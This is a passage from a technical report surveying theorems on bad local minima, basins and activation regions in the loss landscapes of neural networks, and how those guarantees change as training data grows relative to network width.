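The construction is a version of the wrong-sign trap in quadratic networks. Near the chosen point, a small change to the parameters adds to the outputs a combination of a constant, the d input coordinates and their d(d + 1)/2 squares and products, plus negligible terms. The squares can enter with only one sign. Ding and colleagues choose labels for which the constant and linear terms cannot reduce the loss, and the squares could reduce it only with the opposite sign. To choose such labels, they need the values of these 1 + d + d(d + 1)/2 terms across the examples to form linearly independent vectors, which is why the result has a condition on n.

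So the theorem applies only when there are enough training examples. With 8 input coordinates, the minimum is 45. Ding and colleagues regard the condition as mild, but for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, it requires more than 4.7 million examples.

They also proved that with one or two training examples, a single input coordinate and at least as many neurons as examples, the network has no bad local minima for a wide class of activations. They had first conjectured that over-parameterised networks in general have none, and found the counterexample when their proof failed at three examples. They reject the natural extrapolation that the landscape stays free of bad local minima as the training set grows. That extrapolation is the strongest form of the conjecture this report examines, and it fails for non-linear networks with as few as three examples.

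The labels in the general theorem are special. In the three-point example, raising one of the outer labels slightly makes that particular minimum disappear. Two further theorems address this weakness:

- For a network with one input, more than five examples and at least n sigmoid neurons, the labels that produce a bad local minimum fill a region of positive volume.
- For activations with a straight piece, such as ReLU, almost any labels will do once n exceeds d + 1, provided that every hidden layer is wider than the input and the network can fit the data. If every neuron stays on the straight piece for all examples, the network computes a linear function, and no small change improves on the best linear fit.

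Neither theorem shows that training ends at such points. In the three-point example, the trap requires every output weight to be positive. This is as unlikely as all the signs being wrong in a quadratic network, and both become less likely as width grows.

### What survives is the absence of bad basins

A path also leads out of the trap in the three-point example without raising the loss. While all the hidden weights are zero, one output weight can fall slightly below zero and another can rise to compensate, leaving the loss at 2. The neuron with the negative output weight can then bend the graph downwards, towards the peak, and the loss falls. Li, Ding and Sun (2018) prove in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* that every basin in a wide network's loss landscape contains a global minimum. They define a basin as a closed and bounded set of parameters where every point just outside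 the set has a higher loss than every point inside it. Their theorem requires the last hidden layer to have at least n neurons, the inputs to be distinct and the loss to be convex in the network's output. The activation can be any continuous function, and the other hidden layers can have any width.

In a 2020 version of the paper, Li and colleagues divide the proof into three steps. They begin with a class of analytic activations, for which an arbitrarily small change to the parameters makes the hidden outputs independent. From the new point, adjusting the output weights lowers the loss steadily towards its lowest possible value. Yu and Chen established this property, and it rules out bad basins. The rim of a basin is higher than its floor by some fixed amount. A small enough change to the parameters raises the loss by less than half that amount, so the path that follows starts below the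 rim. Because the path only descends, it cannot cross the rim to reach a lower loss outside.

In the second step, Li and colleagues show that these analytic activations can approximate any continuous activation, including ReLU, arbitrarily closely. In the third, they prove that a limit of functions without bad basins has no bad basins either.

Because a basin must be bounded, the theorem does not rule out a valley that extends to infinity, along which the loss keeps falling towards a poor value. Venturi and colleagues' result rules out such valleys too for networks with one hidden layer. Sun and colleagues report a similar theorem for deep networks, but it requires a strictly monotonic activation that takes every real value, so it does not apply to ReLU.

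### Below n neurons

Li and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For any n distinct scalar inputs, they construct labels and a network with n − 1 neurons whose loss has a strict bad minimum. The loss increases in every direction from such a point, so the point is a bad basin by itself. The latest version of the paper extends the construction to a large class of activations.

Each neuron's outputs on the n examples can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. With n − 1 neurons, these points span only a flat sheet that divides the space in two. Li and colleagues place the labels directly off one side of the sheet, so that no change to the output weights improves the fit. They then choose the activation's slope and curvature so that any small change to the hidden weights moves the predictions off the other side, away from the labels. With n neurons, the points can span the whole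 space, and no such sheet exists.

They apply the recipe to one neuron with the Swish activation, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the inputs 0.1, 2 and 3. Labels of about −99.9, −1.2 and 6.5 make w = v = 1 a strict bad minimum. The extreme first label shows how contrived such cases can be. (Other constructions for small networks use more ordinary data.)

Some networks have no bad basins even with fewer than n neurons. Linear and quadratic networks have none at widths that depend only on d, and the two-ray network of the first section needs only two neurons. The converse concerns activations flexible enough that each additional example can impose a new requirement on the hidden layer.

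To show that a width of n is realistic, Li and colleagues compare ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, with two image-recognition networks. The widest layer of VGG has about 3 million neurons, and that of Inception about 1.3 million. The comparison overstates their case. These layers are not the last hidden layers, so a second theorem has to cover them, and it requires the later layers to narrow towards the output and to have monotonic activations. Both theorems concern fully connected networks, whereas VGG and Inception are convolutional, so many of their neurons share the same weights. About 100,000 more photographs would also make the dataset as large as Inception's widest layer. Nguyen and Hein cite networks whose wide layer has fewer neurons than there are training examples, such as one with 400,000 neurons and 1.1 million examples.

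### Constraints and regularisers

Practitioners often limit the size of the weights with a hard constraint or a regulariser (a penalty added to the loss). Lederer (2020), in *Optimization Landscapes of Wide Deep Neural Networks Are Benign*, argues that very wide networks make little sense without such limits. He proves that at a width of 2q(n + 1), where q is the number of outputs, one can fix almost any inner weights and still reach a global minimum by adjusting only the output layer. Training then amounts to a linear regression on arbitrarily transformed data. The rank argument has the same weakness, because it holds even if the hidden layer learns nothing.

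Lederer also objects to theorems about "almost all" parameter settings, because training may end precisely in the exceptional set of volume zero. His own theorem has no exceptions. It guarantees that from every point a path leads to a global minimum without the loss ever rising, for any activation and with or without certain constraints on the weights. But with h hidden layers, each of them must have at least

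2q(n + 1)ʰ

neurons. For one output and 1,000 examples this is 2,002 neurons with one hidden layer, about 2 million per layer with two and about 2 billion with three. Doubling the data roughly doubles the required width in the first case and multiplies it by eight in the last. Lederer leaves open whether so strong a dependence on depth is necessary.

A regulariser can also remove bad local minima. Sun and colleagues describe a method that adds one exponential neuron connected directly from input to output, and a penalty on its weight. For binary classification, every local minimum of the altered loss is then global, provided only that the network can classify all the examples correctly. The method requires no particular width, so it would still apply to a fixed network as the dataset grows, as long as the network can classify every example correctly.

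However, Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019) point out in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* that the extra neuron can turn a bad minimum into a path along which the loss keeps falling forever. Even the three-factor loss (uvw − 1)², which has no bad local minima, has such a path. At u = −1/k, v = √k and w = 1/k, the loss falls towards 1 as k increases, while v goes to infinity.

Liang and colleagues eliminate both problems with a penalty on every weight, but the width of their network depends on n. It has n + 1 neurons that each output the square of a ReLU, and the penalty grows with the cube of the weights. For almost all sufficiently small penalty strengths, every local minimum classifies all the training examples correctly, and no descending path leads to infinity. How small the penalty strength must be depends on the dataset, so new data may require a different penalty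 strength as well as a wider network.

### The surface of exact fits

Cooper's *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* proves that the global minima of a network with p parameters and n training examples form a surface of dimension p − n, because fitting each example imposes one equation on the parameters. The proof assumes smooth activations and may require an arbitrarily small change to the labels. At each point on the surface, the loss curves upwards in n independent directions and is flat, to second order, in the other p − n. If the network has q outputs, each example imposes q equations, so the dimension is p − qn.

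The formula gives the dimension of the surface if the surface exists. Cooper's proof that it exists again requires a last hidden layer with at least n neurons. The theorem does not address bad minima elsewhere.

Consider a network with 8 inputs and 100 neurons in one hidden layer. Each neuron has eight input weights, a bias and an output weight, so p = 1,000. The different guarantees lapse at different times as the dataset grows:

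| Examples (n) | Bad local minima proved for some labels | Bad basins ruled out | Dimension of the surface of exact fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | no | yes | 980 |
| 100 | yes | yes | 900 |
| 101 | yes | no | 899 |
| 500 | yes | no | 500 |
| 1,000 | yes | no | 0 (isolated points) |
| 2,000 | yes | no | usually no exact fit |

### A fixed network and a growing one

For a fixed network, the guarantee against bad basins ends when n exceeds m. In the example this happens at the 101st data point, when the network still has almost ten parameters per example. A network with one hidden layer has d + 2 parameters per neuron, so the more inputs it has, the smaller the fraction of p at which the guarantee ends. Beyond that point bad basins may appear, but the theorems do not show that they must. Because the required width grows without limit as n increases, these results also give no guarantee for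 the population loss at any finite width.

The guarantee continues to hold if the network gains a neuron with every new example. This growth is moderate compared with the width of order n⁶ in the convergence proof by Du and colleagues, because doubling the data only doubles the width. The surface of exact fits also grows. With one hidden layer and m = n, its dimension is (d + 1)n, so with 8 inputs it rises from 900 at 100 examples to 9,000 at 1,000. Images require more parameters per example. A network with one hidden layer needs 3,074 for each CIFAR-10 picture, or about 154 million for the 50,000 pictures in the training set. Even then, bad local minima can remain on the flat parts of the loss surface, and the theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will get past them or bound how long it would take.

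## Networks too small to fit their data exactly

When a network of fixed size has too many noisy training examples to fit exactly, the theorems that require n neurons for n examples no longer apply. Direct constructions show that bad minima can exist in this case, even for a single neuron, and that adding more data does not necessarily remove them.

### Many minima for a single neuron

Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, studied a neuron with no bias that passes a weighted sum of its d inputs through a sigmoid, so p = d. They proved that, under the squared loss, some datasets of n examples produce at least ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima.

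The construction relies on saturation, the flattening of the sigmoid near 0 and 1. With one input x and one weight w, the error on a single example has a dip at the weight that gives the correct output. Far from the dip, the error hardly changes. A large x makes the dip narrow and puts it close to w = 0, while a small x makes it wide and puts it further out. If the inputs differ enough in size, the errors on all the other examples are nearly constant around each dip. The dips then remain when the errors are added, so n examples give n local minima.

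Auer and colleagues illustrate this with two training examples, input 10 with label 0.55 and input 0.7 with label 0.25. The total squared error has a global minimum of about 0.06 near w = 0.02 and a local minimum of about 0.30 near w = −1.57. Between them, the error rises to about 0.32. Gradient descent with small steps from w = −2 ends at the local minimum.

For d inputs, the construction divides the n examples into d equal groups, each using a different coordinate. The loss is then a sum of d functions, each of a single weight, and every combination of one dip per weight is a local minimum. Ten examples with two inputs give five dips per weight and 5 × 5 = 25 minima. A hundred examples with ten inputs give a neuron with only ten parameters ten billion minima. If the neuron has a bias, the guaranteed number falls to (n/2d)^d, again with the fraction rounded down, which is 4 for the ten examples.

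The count rises with n only because each new example has a carefully chosen size. If each of the ten examples appears a thousand times, the average loss does not change, so a neuron with two parameters still has 25 minima with 10,000 examples. The population loss also has 25 minima if the data come from those ten points in equal proportions. Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data ever produce exponentially many minima.

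If the neuron can reproduce all the labels, however, there are no bad minima for any number of examples. Suppose the weights w₀ fit every example. Along a straight line from w₀ to any other point, each output moves steadily away from its label, so the loss rises. From any point with a positive loss, a small step toward w₀ therefore lowers the loss. Because of this contrast, Ding and colleagues think counterexamples are of little interest if the network cannot fit their labels. They were studying wide networks, which can fit their data. But when a dataset outgrows a network, the network normally cannot fit all the labels.

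Changing the loss function also removes the problem. Auer and colleagues define a matching loss for any increasing, differentiable activation, and this loss is convex in the weights for any labels and any number of examples. The matching loss for the sigmoid is cross-entropy, which is standard in classification. This works for a single neuron, but adding a hidden layer makes the loss non-convex again.

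### Traps that copy the best linear model

ReLU neurons do not saturate for large positive inputs, so they need a different construction. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie give one in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* for networks with one output and one hidden layer of at least two neurons. The activation has one slope for positive inputs and another for negative ones, as ReLU does, but the slopes can be as close as 1.001 and 1. If the inputs are distinct and no linear model fits the labels exactly, the loss has a bad local minimum. Nearly all real datasets meet these conditions.

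The proof has two steps.

1. Make the biases so large that every hidden neuron is on for every example, and set the other parameters to give the least-squares fit. This is a local minimum for the same reason as in the theorem by Ding and colleagues on activations with a straight piece: a small enough change leaves the network linear on the data.
2. Find a better point elsewhere. Sort the examples by the linear model's predictions, and cut the list at a place where the errors below the cut do not add up to zero. Two neurons that switch at the cut can raise all the predictions on one side slightly and lower those on the other. With the right choice of direction, this reduces the loss. (A rarer case, in which no such cut exists, needs a longer argument.)

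Neither step limits the number of examples, but the first requires bounded inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian, no finite bias keeps a neuron with non-zero weights active for every possible input, so this argument does not apply to the population loss.

The minimum in this construction does not lie in a bad basin, even when n is far larger than p. One neuron produces the linear fit, and the others are idle. As in Venturi and colleagues' argument, an idle neuron can change without increasing the loss until it becomes useful. Here, it becomes useful when it switches at a point among the data that makes its output correlate with the remaining errors.

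Smooth activations can also produce such minima. Yun and colleagues give an example with three data points and a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) have label 0, and the point halfway between them has label 1. The best linear model predicts 1/3 for every point, for a loss of 1/3 (half the sum of squared errors). With sigmoid, tanh and several other activations, the network has a local minimum with the same predictions, although it can reach zero loss elsewhere. If each point is repeated a thousand times, there are 3,000 examples for nine parameters, but the network still has this local minimum and can still reach zero loss. So a single sigmoid neuron has no bad local minima when it can fit the labels exactly, but a network with two hidden sigmoid neurons can have them.

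Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, extend the ReLU-like case to networks of any depth with at least two neurons in each hidden layer. They prove that bad minima exist whenever the target is not a linear function plus a constant. The activation can be any continuous function that has a straight segment and is not a polynomial, which includes ReLU and ELU but not the sigmoid or softplus. The theorem holds for a broad class of differentiable losses, and for both finite datasets and continuous distributions on a bounded region.

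Earlier proofs had to construct a better set of parameters by hand for each type of network. Christof and Kowalczyk instead use the ability of wide networks to approximate any continuous function. This implies that even a network with one neuron per layer can compute a function that correlates with any given pattern of errors. In a network with two neurons per layer, one chain of neurons can compute the linear fit while the other adds a small multiple of this function, which lowers the loss. The linear fit is therefore a bad minimum because the network can represent more than linear functions.

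The bad minima also form a very large set. Its dimension is at least p − d − 1, or at least p − 1 if the activation has a flat segment, as ReLU does. In the flat case the network's output is the best constant. For 8 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and an output bias, p is 1,001, so the dimension is at least 992, or 1,000 for ReLU. These numbers do not depend on n. By contrast, the surface of exact fits, where it exists, loses one dimension with each example. (Even a set of dimension p − 1 has zero volume, so these figures do not give the chance of ending in it.)

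### Inactive neurons and the failure of gradient descent

A theorem about training itself comes from Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*. They consider ReLU networks with one output under the squared loss, distinct inputs from a bounded box, and independent random starting parameters. Let L be the number of hidden layers, l the largest width among them, and q the chance that a starting parameter is negative. For L of at least two, the probability that the training loss ever reaches or approaches its lowest possible value is at most

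P(zero loss is attainable) + min{ P(fewer than 3 inactive neurons), (1 − q^(l(l+1)))^(L−1) }.

An inactive neuron is one in the first hidden layer that is off, meaning it outputs zero, for every input in the box. The gradient for its weights and bias is then also zero, so stochastic gradient descent never changes them. The same is true of Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, and of any other method that doesn't change a parameter whose gradients have all been zero. A neuron that starts inactive therefore stays inactive under these methods, whatever the step size.

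Do and colleagues prove that a network with at least three inactive neurons cannot attain the lowest loss of the full network if that loss is positive. With one hidden layer, three ReLU neurons can form a narrow tent-shaped function that is non-zero at only one training example. So if the network has an error on any example, replacing three inactive neurons with working ones could correct it without affecting the other examples.

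This also explains the separate term for zero loss. A network that can fit every example may have more neurons than it needs, and inactive ones may do no harm. For a small dataset that term can be 1, which makes the bound useless. The term falls to 0 as noisy examples are added, so the theorem becomes informative when the dataset is too large for the network to fit exactly. Do and colleagues let the network grow without limit, but they require the chance of a zero-loss fit to approach 0, so the dataset must grow as well.

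How often neurons start inactive depends strongly on the number of inputs. Suppose each input lies between −1 and 1, and all weights and biases are initially drawn from the same uniform distribution centred on zero. A neuron with d inputs is inactive if its bias is negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of its weights' absolute values, which has probability 1/(2(d + 1)!). For one input, this is 1/4, so a layer of 20 neurons has fewer than three inactive ones about 9% of the time, and a layer of 50 less than 0.01% of the time. For ten inputs, the probability is about one in 80 million, so a layer would need about 240 million neurons to have three inactive ones on average. The theorem does not apply if the biases start at zero, as they often do in practice.

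The other part of the bound concerns depth. Suppose all the weights and biases leading into a hidden layer after the first start negative. The layer receives only ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so all its neurons are off for every input. No gradient passes back through it, and the network can only ever output a constant. Each additional layer is another chance for this to happen, so at a fixed width the probability of failure approaches 1 as depth increases, provided zero loss is unattainable.

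For q = ½, the numbers are as follows.

| Neurons per layer | Chance that a given later layer starts with only negative parameters | Hidden layers at which the bound on success falls to about one half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 64 | 45 |
| 3 | 1 in 4,096 | 2,800 |
| 5 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 740 million |
| 10 | 1 in 10³³ | 10³³ |

A layer can also be off without having only negative parameters, so the true failure rate is higher. But with this symmetric initialisation, a layer of ten neurons is off for any given example with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the probability that it is off for the whole dataset can be no higher. With hundreds of neurons per layer, it is practically impossible for a layer to be off at the start. The depth result therefore matters mainly for very narrow and very deep networks.

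The theorem does not cover AdamW, a widely used version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at every step. But if an inactive neuron's weights and bias shrink by the same factor, it stays off for the same inputs.

More data does not repair inactive neurons either, because by definition no input in the box turns them on. Do and colleagues report that their earlier work proved a similar failure for the population loss of networks with one hidden layer, under additional assumptions about the target and the input distribution.

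### Whether training gets trapped, and what it costs

The constructions of Auer, Yun, Christof and their colleagues prove that bad minima exist, but not how many starting points lead to them. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, cite studies in which gradient methods avoid bad minima or the minima tend to disappear. Some of these studies concern very wide networks, and others very large amounts of data. Ding and colleagues likewise caution that bad minima do not make networks hard to train in general, although they also cite experiments in which training got stuck on plateaus.

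For the traps that copy a linear model, the theorems give the exact loss, which equals that of the best linear fit. They do not give the network's global minimum, so the gap between the two losses remains unknown in general. Yun and colleagues' proof includes a point with lower loss than the trap, but it does not help estimate this gap. Its predictions differ from the trap's by at most a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring predictions, and that distance usually shrinks as examples are added. Yun and colleagues list the typical size of the gap, and how it depends on the size of the network, as an open problem.

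For example, suppose 1,000 inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with labels |x| plus noise of variance 0.01. The best linear fit is the horizontal line at ½, with an average squared error of about 0.093. Two ReLU neurons can compute |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which leaves an error of about 0.01. This network has seven parameters and cannot fit the noise, yet its error at the trap is about nine times the error of its best solution. With a million examples, both errors would barely change. In general, the gap between them equals the network's advantage over a linear model, so these traps increase error most on the tasks where networks are most useful.

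If the weights and biases are initially drawn from the same symmetric distribution, both neurons in this example are on for all the data with probability 1/16. For ten neurons, the probability is below one in a million. Even from such a start, gradient descent may leave the region before it converges.

Christof and Kowalczyk, citing *On the Stability Properties and the Optimization Landscape of Training Problems* (2020), report that for the squared loss on a finite dataset the gap can be arbitrarily large. This is partly a matter of scale, because multiplying the labels by ten multiplies a squared error by a hundred. They also report that penalising the size of the parameters does not, in general, prevent such minima.

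Under gradient descent, how much the loss rises depends on the kind of failure. A dead layer makes the network's output constant, so its loss is at least the variance of the labels. Inactive neurons in the first layer may raise the loss very little. With one hidden layer, a network in which a quarter of the neurons are inactive trains like one that is a quarter narrower, and it may still reach the best loss possible at that width. The tent argument gives only a tiny lower bound on the gap. If F is the lowest loss possible with the inactive neurons, at least one example has a squared error of F or more, and correcting it lowers the average by at least F/n. With a million examples, the guaranteed gap is one millionth of F.

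Do and colleagues infer that where training succeeds in these settings, it must reach a loss slightly above the minimum. Their theorem does not bound how far above, and they do not conclude that training fails in practice.

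## How much of a ReLU network's parameter space contains bad minima

Bad minima exist in ReLU networks of almost any size, but they may be so rare that training seldom reaches them. Several papers try to measure how rare they are by dividing the parameter space into activation regions and working out which regions can contain a bad minimum. Without a penalty on the weights, the share of bad regions becomes small once the network has somewhat more parameters than training examples, but the width required can be enormous with the usual penalty.

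### Regions and the rank of the Jacobian

In a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, no biases and output weights v_1, …, v_m, each neuron has a vector of input weights w. Each example x_j defines a boundary, w·x_j = 0, at which the neuron switches on or off for that example. With two-dimensional inputs, n examples give n lines through the origin, which divide the plane of possible weights w into 2n wedges. An activation region of the whole network assigns one wedge to each neuron.

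Let A_ij be 1 if neuron i is on for example j, and 0 if it is off. Within a region these values are fixed, and the prediction for example j is

Σ v_i A_ij (w_i·x_j), summed over the neurons i.

The Jacobian is the matrix of output derivatives, with one row per example and one column per parameter. It is the transpose of the table G in the first section, so by the same argument, if its rank is n, a point with zero gradient fits every example exactly. For the hidden weights, row j consists of the blocks v_i A_ij x_j. The values of the hidden weights do not appear in these blocks, and the output weights do not affect the rank as long as none is zero, so the rank needs to be computed only once for the whole region.

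Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If both neurons are on for all three examples, the third row of the Jacobian is the sum of the other two, so the rank is only 2 and a bad minimum is possible. The bad minima where the network matches the best linear model lie in regions like this. If the second neuron is on only for (1, 0), the rows are independent and the region has no bad minimum in its interior.

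The rank cannot exceed md, the number of hidden weights, so the argument fails in every region once n exceeds md. The output weights don't increase the rank, because changing v_i has the same effect as rescaling w_i. For the network discussed earlier, with 8 inputs, 100 neurons and biases, the limit is 900 examples. Full rank also doesn't guarantee that a region contains a global minimum. The region may contain no minimum, in which case the loss keeps falling towards the region's border.

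### Rare by volume as the dataset grows

*No bad local minima* (Soudry and Carmon, 2016) extends the rank argument to all regions at once by adding noise. Its network uses leaky ReLU neurons, which have a small slope instead of zero when off, and a random factor multiplies each neuron's slope on each example, as in some forms of dropout. If n ≤ md, the combinations of data and noise that lower the rank for any one on-off pattern have zero volume. There are at most 2^(nm) patterns, so these exceptions still have zero volume together. So when n ≤ md, every local minimum inside a region has zero loss for almost all data and noise.

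This is a much weaker requirement than n neurons, but the result relies suspiciously heavily on the noise. Soudry and Hoffer (2017), in *Exponentially vanishing sub-optimal local minima in multilayer neural networks*, point out that a tiny amount of noise cannot change the loss at a bad minimum much, because the loss is continuous. If the noise removes the minimum, it has moved it to a border between regions or out to infinity, which is no better.

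Soudry and Carmon's experiments used ordinary ReLU networks without the noise. On random data and on subsets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training classification error reached zero when the first layer had at least as many weights as there were examples. The error was still fairly low when there were slightly more examples than first-layer weights. Soudry and Carmon suggest deliberately adding examples to reach this range, since a perfect fit may encourage overfitting.

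Soudry and Hoffer dropped the noise and let n go to infinity. They assume Gaussian inputs, and their theorem requires the input dimension and the width to grow with the dataset as follows:

√n ≺ d ≼ n and (n log⁴ n)/d ≺ m ≺ n.

Here g ≺ h means that log g / log h tends to a limit below 1, and ≼ allows the limit to equal 1. They measure a region's size by the probability that random Gaussian weights fall in it. Under these conditions, the regions with a bad minimum that misclassifies more than a fraction ε of the examples have a total share of at most about

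exp(−0.23 ε^(3/4) n^(3/4) (md)^(1/4)).

For 10,000 examples, 1,000 inputs, 100 neurons and ε = 10%, the formula gives e^(−727), but the theorem is asymptotic and doesn't guarantee a bound at any particular n.

This result bears on the second reading of the conjecture, in which the network grows with the data. If d grows like n^(3/4), the width can grow like √n. A hundred times as many examples then require only ten times as many neurons, far fewer than the one neuron per example in the theorems on bad basins. The total number of parameters still has to grow faster than the number of examples, in this case rising from 10 per example at n = 10,000 to about 32 per example at n = 1,000,000.

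The requirement that d must grow is less realistic. Collecting more photographs of the same size leaves d unchanged, so the condition √n ≺ d eventually fails. As a rough guide, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the condition would hold for datasets of up to about 9.4 million images.

The theorem also compares the volume of regions containing bad minima with the volume of regions containing a perfect fit. Both may be tiny, so most of the parameter space could contain neither kind of minimum. Soudry and Hoffer prove that the regions with a perfect fit take up a share of at least about exp(−2n log n), and they need the factor log⁴ n to ensure that the bad regions take up even less.

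In experiments, networks with about one parameter per example learned to sort images into two groups. A network with 16 neurons correctly classified all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and one with 89 neurons correctly classified all 70,000 MNIST digits. Both had slightly fewer parameters than examples. A network with 105 neurons misclassified 0.1% of 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. A network can classify every picture correctly without reaching zero squared loss, so these results do not show that training reached a global minimum.

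### Most regions are good, but many do not exist

Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, removed the need for Gaussian inputs and infinite n by counting regions. For almost all datasets, they prove that at most a fraction ε of the 2^(nm) on-off patterns can have a bad minimum in the interior with non-zero output weights, provided that

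m ≥ n/d and m ≥ C log(n/(εd))

for some constant C. The proof splits the examples into d groups of about n/d each. The on-off values for one group form a table of zeros and ones, and if every such table has independent columns, the Jacobian has rank n for almost all inputs. A random square table of zeros and ones rarely has dependent columns, and the probability falls exponentially with its size.

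The count includes patterns that no setting of the weights can produce, a caveat that Montúfar (2024), in *Mildly Overparametrized ReLU Nets*, a set of lecture slides by one of the paper's authors, states outright. For inputs in general position, the number of patterns that do occur is

(2 Σ C(n − 1, k))^m, with k running from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n − 1, k) is a binomial coefficient. With ten examples and three inputs, a neuron has 92 possible patterns out of 1,024. For four neurons, only about 0.0065% of the patterns in the theorem exist. The theorem could hold with ε = 1% even if every real region were bad.

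When the input dimension d is at least the number of training examples n, every activation pattern corresponds to a nonempty region of parameter space, so the guarantee applies to actual regions. If d is fixed, adding data soon makes n larger than d. For d strictly between 1 and n, Karhadkar and colleagues leave open what share of the nonempty regions cont
ain bad minima.

With a single input and biases, they can list the real regions. Each neuron switches once along the line, which gives 2n patterns. The Jacobian has full rank if at least one neuron switches in each gap between neighbouring inputs and at least one is on for all of them. If the patterns are random, this is the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect a full set. A width of

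m ≥ 2n log(n/ε)

is enough for all but a fraction ε of the regions, and the result also covers minima on the borders. For 100 examples and ε = 1%, this means 1,842 neurons. With about 1,981 neurons of each output sign, all but 1% of the regions also contain a global minimum with zero loss. So even in this favourable case the proof asks for more neurons than examples, although the number of parameters needed grows only slightly faster than n.

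When parameter space is measured by volume, the sufficient width depends on how close together the inputs are. If n inputs lie between −1 and 1 and no two are closer than φ, a width of (4/φ) log(n/ε) is sufficient. For 1,000 evenly spaced inputs and ε = 1%, that is about 23,000 neurons. If the 1,000 inputs are random, the smallest gap is typically around 2/n², or two millionths, and the width rises to about 23 million. A neuron can only distinguish two nearly identical inputs if it switches between them, and few random neurons switch in such a small gap.

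For more inputs, the theorem on volume has the condition

m ≥ (8/γ²) log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(n/d + 1),

where γ measures how well random neurons distinguish the examples. It equals ½ for mutually orthogonal inputs. If two inputs are separated by an angle of 1.8 degrees, γ is at most 0.01, and with 100 inputs and ε = 1% the first term alone exceeds 700,000 neurons. Adding examples in a fixed dimension brings some of them closer together, so γ shrinks and the requirement rises faster than n/d suggests.

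The width needed in experiments was much smaller. Karhadkar and colleagues drew Gaussian inputs and random weights and computed the Jacobian's rank, repeating this 100 times for each combination of n, d and m. The Jacobian almost always had full rank in wide networks but often lacked it in narrower ones. For a fixed d, the width at which this changed grew linearly with n, with a smaller slope for larger d. When d grew in proportion to n, the required width stayed constant. Random Gaussian inputs are better separated than real data, which often contain near-duplicates, so these experiments probably show the smallest width needed.

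### Weight decay makes good regions rarer

A standard regulariser is a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2026), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, study the loss

(1/n) Σ (f_θ(x_j) − y_j)² + λ|θ|²,

where |θ|² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and λ is a positive constant. They prove that almost all regions that exist contain a global minimum and no bad one if the width is at least of order

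min(n^d, 2^n) log(n/ε).

Adding a convex penalty can make the problem harder. Every exact fit is a global minimum without the penalty, and there are a great many of them, but the penalty rules out all except those with the smallest weights.

The proof relies on an earlier result that some global minimum uses at most n + 1 active neurons. Any region that includes the on-off patterns of those neurons is good, because the remaining neurons can be set to zero. So the proof is another coupon collector's problem, but the coupons are now all the possible patterns of a neuron. Counting the sign of its output weight, there are

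4 Σ C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1.

If this number is N and each neuron's pattern is an independent random draw, N log((n + 1)/ε) neurons are enough to collect the n + 1 patterns needed with probability 1 − ε. The table compares this width, for three inputs and ε = 10%, with the smallest width at which the Jacobian can have rank n, which is the relevant width without the penalty.

| Examples (n) | Patterns per neuron (N) | Width that makes 90% of regions good, with weight decay | Smallest width for rank n |
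|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 184 | 865 | 4 |
| 20 | 764 | about 4,100 | 7 |
| 40 | 3,124 | about 18,800 | 14 |
| 100 | 19,804 | about 137,000 | 34 |

For three inputs, doubling the data roughly quadruples the number of patterns. In general, the number grows like n^(d−1), slightly slower than the n^d in the theorem. With ten inputs and 100 examples, N is about 7.7 trillion.

Boursier and colleagues show that a requirement of this size can be unavoidable. Suppose the inputs are mutually orthogonal and λ is not too large, and let n* be the number of positive or negative labels, whichever is greater. Then at most a fraction m·2^(−n*) of the regions contain a global minimum. With 20 positive and 20 negative labels, a network with 1,000 neurons has a global minimum in fewer than 0.1% of its regions. Orthogonal inputs are therefore close to the worst case with weight decay, although they are the best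 case in the volume theorem, which has no weight decay.

However, at most d inputs can be mutually orthogonal, so this lower bound does not apply to a dataset that grows at a fixed d. "Bad minimum" also has a milder meaning here. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* proves that, on orthogonal data, training without a penalty can fit every example with a width of order log n. A network narrower than the huge threshold misses only the exact fit with the smallest weights. Boursier and colleagues leave open how much larger its weights are, but suspect that the difference is often small.

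### Large and small initial weights

Even a network above the threshold may not reach a global minimum. Boursier and colleagues construct datasets with n = d ≥ 3 on which gradient descent with infinitely small steps fails at every width of at least two. If the initial weights and λ are small enough, the network ends up equivalent to a single neuron with probability at least 1 − (3/4)^m. It fits the data almost perfectly, but a network with neurons pointing in at least two directions would achieve a lower penalised loss. The end point is usually a saddle rather than a local minimum, because changing the weights of a neuron that has shrunk to zero could still lower the penalised loss.

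They confirmed this with 100 neurons, up to five inputs and λ = 10⁻⁵. From small initial weights, training ended with all the active neurons pointing the same way. From large ones, it slowly reached a global minimum with smaller weights. The network fitted the data within about a thousand passes, but its neurons only started to line up in fewer directions after around ten million.

Boursier and colleagues conclude that the share of good regions matters mainly when the initial weights are large. The hidden weights then stay nearly random until the network fits the data, so the region the network occupies at that stage resembles one drawn at random. Their argument is informal but supported by experiments, and they say a theory of the later phase is still missing.

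### What the share of bad regions says about training

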